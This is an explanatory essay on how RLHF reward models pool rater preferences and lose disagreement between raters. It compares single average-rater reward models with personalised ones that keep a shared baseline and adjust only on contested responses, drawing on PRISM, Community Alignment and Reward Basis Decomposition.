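# Average-Rater Baselines and the Personalisation of Contested AI Responses

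## How preference data become a reward model, and what happens to disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on it to shape how their models respond. The people who judge the output, known as raters, do not always agree, but the usual method turns all their judgements into one scoring rule for everybody. One proposed alternative treats what raters have in common as the view of an average rater, and adapts to the individual user only where people really differ.

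### From choices to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect people's preferences between its responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

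InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its earlier model GPT-3, is the classic case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using a screening test to choose 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, then ranked alternative outputs for prompts from a set of about 33,000. Each ranking shows which output was preferred in every possible pair. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences were those of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

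RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Much of the rest uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, preference data matter mostly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People are likely to differ on both.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to response y when the prompt is x. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

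P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is struggling with a loss. Response y consoles him in secular terms, and response y′ appeals to his faith. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The model predicts that raters will pick the secular response about 73% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

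The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to minimise the average of a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all comparisons. In the example, a rater who picks the secular response adds a penalty of 0.31, and one who picks the religious response adds 1.31. If this were the only pair in the data and 73% of choices went to the secular response, a score difference of 1.0 would fit best. The Bradley–Terry model treats the other 27% of choices as noise around a single underlying strength for each response, not as evidence of different tastes.

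Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In further training, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n selection, the language model stays unchanged, and the system samples n responses to a prompt and delivers the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is simple, but it can take a lot of computation because the system must generate n responses before the user sees one, and it can only deliver responses that the language model already produces. A third method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. It uses the same logistic formula, so it treats disagreement the same way.

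### Where the disagreement goes

Raters often disagree, even on dull material. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to text summaries, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters and the hardest comparisons to about 85%. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was probably error that voting removes.

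Disagreement appears greater on more sensitive material. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Each response had about three raters on average, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. That figure overstates how divided people were, because "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different ratings on the five-point scale. The prompts also concerned gender, and the responses came from a model with no safety filtering. Neither study's agreement rate separates settled differences between people from differences that arose because raters might have answered differently on another day.

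The usual fit cannot show it either, because it discards the rater's identity. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, spell out what this implies. Each record in a standard dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner, with no entry for who chose. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such records amounts to assuming that

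P(y preferred to y′, given x) = the average, over people h, of P(y preferred to y′, given x and h).

The reward model represents only the left side, which is an average opinion weighted by the number of comparisons each rater supplied. It does not capture the spread of opinion around that average. Barreto and colleagues liken this to assuming there is a single user whose preferences match the average.

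Two hypothetical populations show how preference data can hide disagreement. In one, everyone is nearly indifferent between y and y′ and picks y 51% of the time. In the other, 51% of people always pick y and 49% always pick y′. A developer who asks many raters once each will see y picked 51% of the time in both populations and fit the same difference in reward, about 0.04. But the variance between people in their probability of picking y is zero in the indifferent population and about 0.25, close to the maximum, in the divided one. Only the divided population has the stable differences between people that make a response contested in the sense that matters for personalisation. To tell the two populations apart, the developer needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

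Barreto and colleagues use the divided population to argue that no rule that ignores who the user is can do well. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of people every time, and sampling answers in proportion to their popularity fails everybody about half the time. They then recast the choice as a game. A player who must pick a response before learning who the user is can do no better than 51% in this example, while one who first learns the user's identity, and knows that user's taste, succeeds every time. In the indifferent population this knowledge doesn't help, since 51% is the best possible score either way. The gain from personalisation therefore depends on how much preferences vary between users, which is information the pooled fit discards.

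The example is deliberately extreme. It treats each response as a success or a failure, but a user who gets their second choice of two good answers may hardly mind. It also assumes that every preference on both sides should be served.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, make the same complaint more generally, arguing that RLHF fits the average preference and treats human variation as noise when it is signal. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate with the single question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

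Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralist model would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Someone has to decide where the range of reasonable answers ends, and making it too wide gives false balance to views with little support.

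A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would answer the question about streets consistently with that priority. The developer has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and defining a perspective too broadly risks stereotyping the people who hold it.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as it occurs in some population. If half the residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives those answers at those rates. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it requires a choice of population, and the model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

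Sampling answers in proportion, which does so badly in the 51–49 example, is distributional pluralism applied to a single user. It would suit a researcher who is piloting an opinion poll, but not a person who wants help. The forms of pluralism therefore serve different purposes, and success at one is no evidence of success at another.

Personalisation does not quite fit any of the three forms of pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as related to them but not as a fourth form, arguing that predicting one person's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. It is closest to steerable pluralism, but the system may have to infer the user's perspective from their choices when they have not stated one.

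### Two datasets that keep the rater's identity

Personalising responses from people's choices requires records of who chose what. A pseudonymous number for each rater is enough, but much of the older public data lacks it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that one widely used set of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people and no breakdown by person. Outsiders also cannot study the data behind most deployed systems. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Research on individual differences therefore relies heavily on two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment.

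Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Each then normally held six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on a subject that divides people where they live. Participants wrote the opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models out of a pool of 21, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and in each later turn the participant rated two responses from that model. The researchers instructed the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway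 the ratings.

The result is 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, all linked to the raters' profiles. This link allowed Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) to bring back 530 of the same people two years later and test personalised models on them in *PRISM-X*.

PRISM's raters don't overlap, because participants wrote their own prompts and each prompt has one rater. Some participants asked the same thing (one cluster of prompts, around "Does God exist?", includes seven religious and seven irreligious people), but they didn't choose from the same fixed set of responses. If two participants prefer different kinds of answer, the difference may be due to the people, the wording of their prompts or the responses they were offered.

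Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta assembled, fills part of this gap. Its 3,603 raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In conversations of two to four turns, they picked the best of four responses at each turn. Raters wrote some of the opening prompts, and the others came from a fixed list, which let at least ten people judge the same set of responses for each of 2,582 prompts. The design creates no such overlap in later turns, where raters always wrote the prompt. Two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English, and raters explained 44% of the choices in writing.

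The responses in Community Alignment were also generated differently from PRISM's. Zhang and colleagues had found that language models give rather similar answers by default. When they drew four responses from one model, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none emphasised economic and physical security. A rater who would prefer the religious consolation cannot choose it if all four responses are secular. For opening turns, they therefore asked a model to write three responses together that would represent diverse values, and added an ordinary response as the fourth. This gave raters more to disagree about, so the amount of disagreement in the dataset is weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbot users would disagree over ordinary responses.

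The 15,000 participants often attributed to Community Alignment took part in a separate survey, which the polling company YouGov ran for Zhang and colleagues in the same five countries. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes Community Alignment as a 15,000-participant study. In that survey, each respondent saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses: one balanced, two at opposite ends of a dimension of values, and one ordinary response from a language model. Roughly 5,000 people therefore saw each prompt, far more overlap than in either dataset, but each person made few choices.

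| | PRISM | Community Alignment | YouGov survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 15,000 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 | 5 |
| Source of prompts | Raters | Raters and a fixed list | Fixed list of 60 |
| Responses per choice | Up to 4, then 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Choices per person | 19 (median) | 67 (median) | 20 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | About 5,000 |

In the table, each pick from a set of responses counts as one choice. A pick from four responses yields three pairwise comparisons, the winner against each loser, so the typical Community Alignment rater supplies about 200 comparisons. The three comparisons from each pick are not independent evidence, because they come from a single decision.

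There are three competing positions on how to use preference data. The first fits a single reward model to the average rater and uses it for everyone. The second gives each person a separate reward function. The third, a middle position suggested by Barreto and colleagues, models the opinions that coincide as an "average user" and adapts to the individual only where there is enough legitimate disagreement. It does not adapt to denial of facts or breaches of widely held ethical norms. The choice among the three depends on whether preference data reveal stable differences between individuals, whether developers can find the contested responses, and whether anyone can reliably tell legitimate disagreement from error or a breach of ethical limits.

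## The case for one reward model fitted to the average rater

Developers usually fit a single reward model and use it for everyone, and there are good arguments for doing so. People want many of the same things from an answer. Anyone who asks how to renew a passport wants the steps to be correct, complete and easy to follow. Good answers also tend to be good in several ways at once. Barreto and colleagues simulated four raters who each cared about only one quality (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions), using scores that OpenAI's GPT-4 had given to responses in a public dataset. All four agreed on 54% of comparisons, and at least three agreed on 85%. These raters were artificial, and nearly everybody approves of all four qualities, so researchers still need to measure how well a shared reward model predicts real people's choices.

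*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if a crowd is consistent about a pair of options, a single reward model fitted to unlimited pooled data will rank the pair as the crowd does. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to give every option its own score. Real reward models use one set of parameters for all responses, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report a proof that a simple linear model can rank two responses in the opposite order to every rater. This happens when fitting the other comparisons reduces the total penalty more than fitting that one would. This second proof does not show how common such failures are.

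A pooled model also has more data to learn from, because it can use every rater's choices. Even PRISM and Community Alignment hold only a few dozen choices from a typical rater, which is little data for modelling one person. In simulations in *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), trying to learn differences in taste from too few comparisons per person made predictions worse than ignoring those differences.

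A single model is also easier to inspect. Researchers and journalists can test the same system that the public uses, and a fault in it affects enough people that someone is likely to notice, whereas a fault in one user's personal scores may never be noticed. A single model also doesn't need a profile of anyone's religion or politics. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation risks narrowing the information people see and reinforcing what they already believe. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a system which cannot tell what type of person it is serving needs one policy (one rule for choosing responses) for everyone. They add that one policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

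### Why the average reward is a natural target

Shirali and colleagues consider how a single model should combine the tastes of people who differ. They suppose that the population has several types of people, each with its own reward function, and argue that the policy should maximise the average reward across types, weighted by the number of people in each.

A person's choices depend only on the differences between their scores, so adding 10 to all of those scores changes nothing that anyone could observe. A rule for combining people should therefore give the same answer before and after such a shift. Suppose one person scores response A at 3 and response B at 2, while another scores A at 1 and B at 4. A rule that maximises the lowest score, to protect whoever is worst off, would pick B (lowest score 2) over A (lowest score 1). Now add 10 to both of the second person's scores. Her choices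 don't change, but the lowest scores become 3 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks A. The average favours B by one point in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums of rewards meet this requirement. Weighting everyone equally is the obvious choice, though they accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

The proof does not remove one weakness of averaging. Averaging treats one person's gap of 3 as three times another's gap of 1, but the data measure a gap only by how consistently someone chooses. A person who always picks the shorter answer without caring much will show a larger gap than someone who hesitates over a choice that matters a great deal to them. According to Halpern and colleagues, the time people take to choose can carry information about how strongly they feel, which is lost when only the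 choice is recorded.

### What pooled fitting computes instead

Standard methods do not maximise the average reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by a reward gap of 1.5, and 40% prefer B by a gap of 3. The average gap in A's favour is

0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.3,

so B has the higher average reward. But people in the majority pick A with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818, and people in the minority pick it with probability σ(−3) = 0.047. The share of pooled choices that go to A is

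0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.51,

so a reward model fitted to the pooled data gives A the higher score.

The results differ because the logistic function flattens out. Doubling a gap from 1.5 to 3 raises the chance of picking the favourite only from 82% to 95%, so the minority's larger gap hardly adds to its share of the choices. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues show that it would reach the average reward only if people's average choice probability equalled the logistic function of their average gap. Here the average probability is 0.51, but the logistic function of the average gap, σ(−0.3), is 0.43.

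Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already worked out what pooled fitting computes when there are more than two responses. It ranks them by Borda count, which takes its name from an eighteenth-century voting rule:

Borda count of y = the average, over alternatives y′, of P(y preferred to y′).

A response's Borda count is how often it beats the alternatives. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their actual win rates. This holds exactly only with unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response. The mathematics goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what this mathematics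 implies when the data omit something that influenced the choices, such as who made them.

One example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Pooled feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to say less about the grants. This is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss to the students who need the money.

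Pooled fitting sometimes gets the average right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it ranks responses by their average reward if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The ranking can be wrong when some responses divide people more than others.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Medium-length summaries win the Borda count even though long and short ones have higher average rewards. They call this promoting mediocrity, but one could also call it a reasonable compromise, since the medium length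 is nobody's last choice. However, the Borda count does not reliably protect minorities. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive response wins 56% of choices, although its average reward is lower.

More awkwardly, the Borda count depends on which responses the raters happened to see. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help. They also estimated rewards for groups of different political leanings on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. The average reward does not depend on how often each answer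 appears. Language models also produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can distort the scores in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

"The average rater" can therefore mean several things, and a developer who defends fitting it needs to specify which average. In the example, the mean of people's rewards favours B, while the mean of their choice probabilities, which determines the Borda count, favours A. Many developers take a majority vote among raters before fitting anything, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. With only A and B, the majority vote also favours A, but with more responses it can differ from the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a response can beat every other one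 head-to-head and still lose on Borda count.

### What it takes to recover the average reward

Anonymous comparisons cannot determine the average reward, however many are collected. As in the earlier 51–49 example, a population of nearly indifferent people could produce the same pooled data as the divided population here, but the nearly indifferent population's average would favour A instead of B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for raters who always pick the response with the higher reward, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice.

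A developer with only anonymous data can still limit the loss in average reward. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to produce responses that people prefer to those of any rival policy, without first converting the comparisons to scores. In the worst case, it comes as close to the highest average reward as any method using one anonymous comparison per rater can, apart from small terms. That worst-case gap can still be large, and it grows as people's choices follow their rewards more sharply.

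A little information about raters helps. Shirali and colleagues' first remedy requires only pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person. From these pairs the developer can estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people, the quantity that separates an indifferent population from a divided one. Shirali and colleagues use it to estimate the variance of the reward gap, and then correct direct preference optimisation with the approximation

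average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap,

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. In the A/B example the variance is 4.86, and the correction raises the predicted share for A from 0.43 to 0.51, which is what the pooled data show. But the developer has to estimate the variance, and for differences this large their formula would give only about 2.4, even with perfect data. That may help to explain why, in their simulations, a stronger correction than the theory calls for worked better. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can even identify the whole distribution of types, but only under stronger assumptions about the form of people's rewards.

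If someone from every type labels every comparison, Shirali and colleagues have a training method that is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it finds the best policy for the average reward. The method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B depend only on the sum of everyone's gaps. The A/B example can be recast as five equally common types, three preferring A by 1.5 and two preferring B by 3. The gaps sum to −1.5, so unanimous votes for B are e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as common as unanimous votes for A, and the method correctly favours B.

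The drawback is that these five types would vote unanimously only about 7 times in 1,000, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent method that trains the policy directly on such votes must discard every vote that shows disagreement. They therefore find a tension between consistency and sample efficiency, which is how well a method uses limited data.

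The researchers tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three simulated types of rater who wanted long, short and medium-length text. A reward model fitted to anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test comparisons, and the unanimity method raised this to 93.9%. For direct preference optimisation, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The test favoured the unanimity method because the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each comparison until all three types agreed, so every comparison could be used. The 89.6% figure supports ordinary pooling because, for tastes this simple, the reward model was usually right about the average despite fitting the wrong target.

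To get both consistency and efficiency, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type of rater, averaging the scores and relabelling the comparisons with the result. This requires more training and storage. It also weakens the argument from privacy, because the developer has to link each rater's choices and model their tastes, even though users can stay anonymous. The developer could instead use the same records to split each reward into a shared part and a personal part, and adapt to users.

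### An average that matches nobody

In the A/B example, nobody has a reward gap of −0.3 or picks A 51% of the time. An average over people who differ may describe none of them, so critics can fairly ask whom the single model is supposed to serve. Shirali and colleagues reply that the resulting policy is a "functional tool for decision-making", and that nobody should use it to represent what the population values. Such a policy can be useful without matching any one person's preferences, as a bus timetable can serve a town well without matching any passenger's ideal departure time.

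That reply is convincing when the losses are small or fall on different people each time, but less so when the same people always lose, as Barreto and colleagues fear for those with unusual preferences. Replacing the Borda count with the average reward would help only those minorities whose choices show large gaps in reward, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the example, B wins because 40% of people feel strongly, whatever their reasons.

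Siththaranjan and colleagues train a single reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one number, so the developer can judge a response cautiously, by the bottom of its range. They tested this on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels without recording which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method does not require rater identities. It avoids divisive responses but cannot give either side what it wants, and the range may also widen simply because raters are inconsistent.

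### Agreement produced by instructions

The claim that people mostly want the same things rests partly on datasets in which raters agree. Barreto and colleagues cite an argument by Chen and colleagues that rigid labelling instructions may have produced some of this agreement. Chen and colleagues argue in *PAL* that raters given a strict rubric apply its criteria instead of expressing their own preferences. One of their examples is Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images. In its training portion, users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 image pairs that more than one of them had labelled. Another example is the dataset behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose creators kept only raters who agreed well enough with the researchers.

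Chen and colleagues model each person as a blend of a few typical tastes, called prototypes. On the summary data, a model with one prototype predicted 59.3% of choices correctly and a model with five predicted 59.7%, so allowing for differences between people improved accuracy very little. The researchers also created artificial differences in taste in Pick-a-Pic by adding colour filters to the images and giving two groups of users different favourite colours. When these artificial preferences were strongest, their model reached 95.2% accuracy, against 75.4% for a single reward model.

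The method can evidently find differences between raters when they are large enough, but this does not show that instructions removed such differences from the original data. Chen and colleagues did not collect the same comparisons with and without a rubric, and users may have agreed about many images because one was plainly better. An accuracy of 59% is also close enough to chance that the summary data could contain differences their model was too weak to detect.

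Defenders of the single model can also argue that some instructions should produce agreement, such as telling raters to mark down summaries that misstate the original. This is a sound defence for accuracy and safety, but it gives "the average rater" another meaning, a typical judge applying the developer's standard. High agreement among such judges is weak evidence that users would agree if they judged by their own tastes.

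## The case for a shared baseline with personal adjustments on contested responses

The average-user proposal is meant to let a developer keep most of the advantages of a single reward model and still respond to differences in taste. Barreto and colleagues made the proposal in the closing discussion of the first version of their paper (March 2025), but they did not give an algorithm or test it. The method they did test gives each user personal weights that affect the score of every response, so its results do not show whether confining adaptation to contested responses helps.

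The case for a shared baseline with personal adjustments on contested responses is plausible. A personal reward function adds little to an answer about renewing a passport, and may make it worse if the system has misjudged the user's preferences. But the average rater's view is a poor guide to whether a bereaved user wants religious or secular consolation.

### Where knowing the user helps

The game that Barreto and colleagues describe puts a figure on the value of knowing the user. Let z be a person's chance of preferring the first of two responses, and let E stand for the average over people. For a system that does not know who is asking, the best expected success rate is

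max(E z, 1 − E z).

For a system that knows each user's z, it is

E max(z, 1 − z).

The second figure is never lower than the first, and the difference between them is the most that knowing the user can add.

| Chance of preferring the first response | Success without knowing the user | Success knowing the user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
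| Everyone at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

When everyone has a 0.95 probability of favouring a response, the average rater is already right about nearly everybody. Votes split evenly when everyone's probability is 0.5, and also when half the people are at 0.9 and half at 0.1, but only the divided population benefits from a system that knows the user.

The gain comes entirely from people who lean against the more popular response. If the first response is more popular, anyone with z above 0.5 receives it with or without personalisation. With personalisation, someone with z below 0.5 receives the second response instead, and their chance of being satisfied rises from z to 1 − z, a gain of 1 − 2z. In the divided population, half the people gain 0.8 each, so the average gain across the whole population is 0.4.

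The last row of the table shows that stable differences between people are not enough to justify personalisation. Half the people strongly prefer the first response and half barely prefer it, so z has a variance of 0.04, but nobody prefers the second. A developer who personalised wherever the variance was high would waste effort on comparisons like this one.

Mistakes in personalisation also matter. Suppose that 90% of comparisons resemble the first row and 10% resemble the second. Perfect knowledge of every user would raise the overall success rate from 90.5% to 94.5%. A real system has to infer tastes from a few choices, and some of its errors will fall on comparisons where people agree. If it reverses 5% of those, each reversal cuts the chance of success from 95% to 5%. The total loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 4 percentage points, which cancels the whole gain. A system that personalised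 only the contested comparisons would avoid this loss.

Barreto and colleagues' theory offers general support for this. They derive an upper bound on how much worse a fitted model can do on new data than the best model of its kind. If everyone has the same preferences, allowing the model to distinguish between people cannot improve the best achievable result, and it generally loosens the bound, so the developer may need more data to reach the same accuracy. If people disagree, distinguishing between them can substantially improve the best achievable result. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, so the extra data needed may be modest. However, the bound applies to the model as a whole and does not prove that a developer should decide whether to personalise comparison by comparison.

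### Splitting the reward into two parts

To implement the proposal, a developer needs a reward model with separate shared and personal parts. Reward Basis Decomposition, a method Eldagla and colleagues published in November 2026, provides one.

It starts from a reward model that has already been trained, and keeps that model fixed. For each prompt x and response y, the fixed model produces an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the response. The method then learns a small number of directions in this space, eight in the main configuration, which form the columns of a matrix V. Each direction is a candidate quality that people might reward or penalise. Person u's reward is a weighted sum of the response's scores on these directions:

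r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

The average-rater baseline is the set of weights w̄ that everyone shares, and each person u also has their own weights δ_u, which make up the personal deviation.

The set of common directions comes from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for learning a new user's tastes from a few examples. LoRe gives each person a single set of weights with no shared part, and requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Eldagla and colleagues drop that requirement so that one person can penalise what another rewards.

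The developer fits V, w̄ and all the deviations together. Write Δ for the embedding of the chosen response minus the embedding of the rejected one. The quantity to minimise is

−[average over comparisons of log σ(Δ · V(w̄ + δ_u))] + λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × [average over people of ‖Vδ_u‖²].

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, except that each comparison uses the reward of the person who made it. As in the ordinary pooled fit, raters count in proportion to the number of comparisons they supply. LoRe averages within each person first, so its raters count equally. The second and third terms discourage large shared rewards and large deviations. The researchers choose the penalty strengths λ_pop and λ_δ by checking accuracy on held-out comparisons.

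For a new user, the developer freezes V and w̄ and fits only δ_u. Before the user has made any choices, the penalty holds δ_u at zero, so the user gets the baseline. As choices accumulate, they can outweigh the penalty and move δ_u away from zero. Comparing the fitted model with one in which every δ_u is zero tests what the deviations add. On PRISM and Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable improvement in held-out accuracy from the deviations.

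### What counts as shared

The choices alone cannot determine how to divide a preference between w̄ and δ_u, because the predictions depend only on their sum. Adding any constant to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves the predictions unchanged.

Suppose two people judge consolations on two features, clarity and religious content, and V leaves these features unchanged. Both give clarity a weight of 1, but one gives religious content a weight of 1.5 and the other −1.5. The obvious split is w̄ = (1, 0) with deviations (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5), but w̄ = (1, 1.5) with deviations (0, 0) and (0, −3) fits the data equally well. Religious content is a matter of personal taste under the first split, while under the second, liking it is the norm and one person is an exception.

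In their main configuration, Eldagla and colleagues set λ_pop to 0.01 and λ_δ to 10. The first split then has a total penalty of 0.01 × 1 + 10 × 2.25 = 22.51, and the second has 0.01 × 3.25 + 10 × 4.5 = 45.03, so the fit selects the first. For any given set of personal weights, the split with the lowest total penalty makes w̄ equal to their plain average multiplied by λ_δ / (λ_δ + λ_pop). With these settings the multiplier is about 0.999. If the developer swapped the two values, it would be about 0.001, and almost nothing would count as shared.

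The strength of the penalties also affects which average the baseline represents. When data is plentiful and the penalties are light, with λ_δ still much the larger, the baseline's reward is close to the average of people's rewards, which is the target that Shirali and colleagues defend. As λ_δ grows, the deviations shrink towards zero and w̄ alone must fit everyone's choices, so the baseline approaches the ordinary pooled fit. In the earlier example, where 60% of people prefer A by 1.5 and 40% prefer B by 3, raising λ_δ would switch the baseline from favouring B to favouring A.

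Accuracy may be little help in choosing this setting. Eldagla and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10 for each penalty, and validation accuracy differed by only about 0.001 between settings. Changing the random starting point of the fit could change accuracy by 0.03. A developer who cares what the baseline contains needs some other basis for choosing a setting.

### How the deviations concentrate on contested comparisons

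The split can direct personalisation to contested comparisons without anyone labelling them as contested, as the example of the same two people shows. Here w̄ = (1, 0) and their deviations are (0, ±1.5).

In one comparison, the first consolation is much clearer than the second and slightly more religious, so the feature gap is (2, 0.2). The reward gaps are 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 for one person and 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 for the other, and they pick the first consolation with probabilities 0.91 and 0.85. In another comparison, the two consolations are about equally clear but the first is far more religious, so the feature gap is (0.1, 1). The reward gaps are 1.6 and −1.4, and the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.20. By the formula above, knowing the user adds nothing in the first comparison and 0.30 in the second.

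The deviations are the same in both comparisons, but they change the outcome only in the second, because those responses differ mainly in the feature on which the two people differ. These two people prefer different responses if the gap in religious content is more than two thirds of the gap in clarity, and otherwise they agree.

This depends on estimating the deviations well. Suppose the first person happened to pick several unclear answers in her few comparisons, and the fit gave her a deviation of (−1.2, 1.5). Her total weight on clarity would be −0.2. For the feature gap (2, 0.2), her reward gap would be −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the system would narrowly choose the unclear consolation. The penalty on deviations makes such errors smaller, but it applies equally to all features, including the ones that everybody values.

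### An explicit gate

A developer could add that protection with a gate, a rule that switches the personal deviation on only where disagreement exceeds a threshold:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + g(x) δ_u), where g(x) is 1 if disagreement on prompt x is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

When the gate is closed, errors in δ_u cannot affect the response. An auditor could also check a single model on all prompts where the gate stays closed, so part of the argument for using one reward model still applies.

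The gate has its own drawbacks. The developer has to estimate disagreement for prompts that nobody has rated, and any contested prompt that the gate misses gets no personalisation. In the earlier calculation, a gate that missed half of the contested comparisons would keep only 2 of the 4 percentage points. Nearly identical prompts can also get different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

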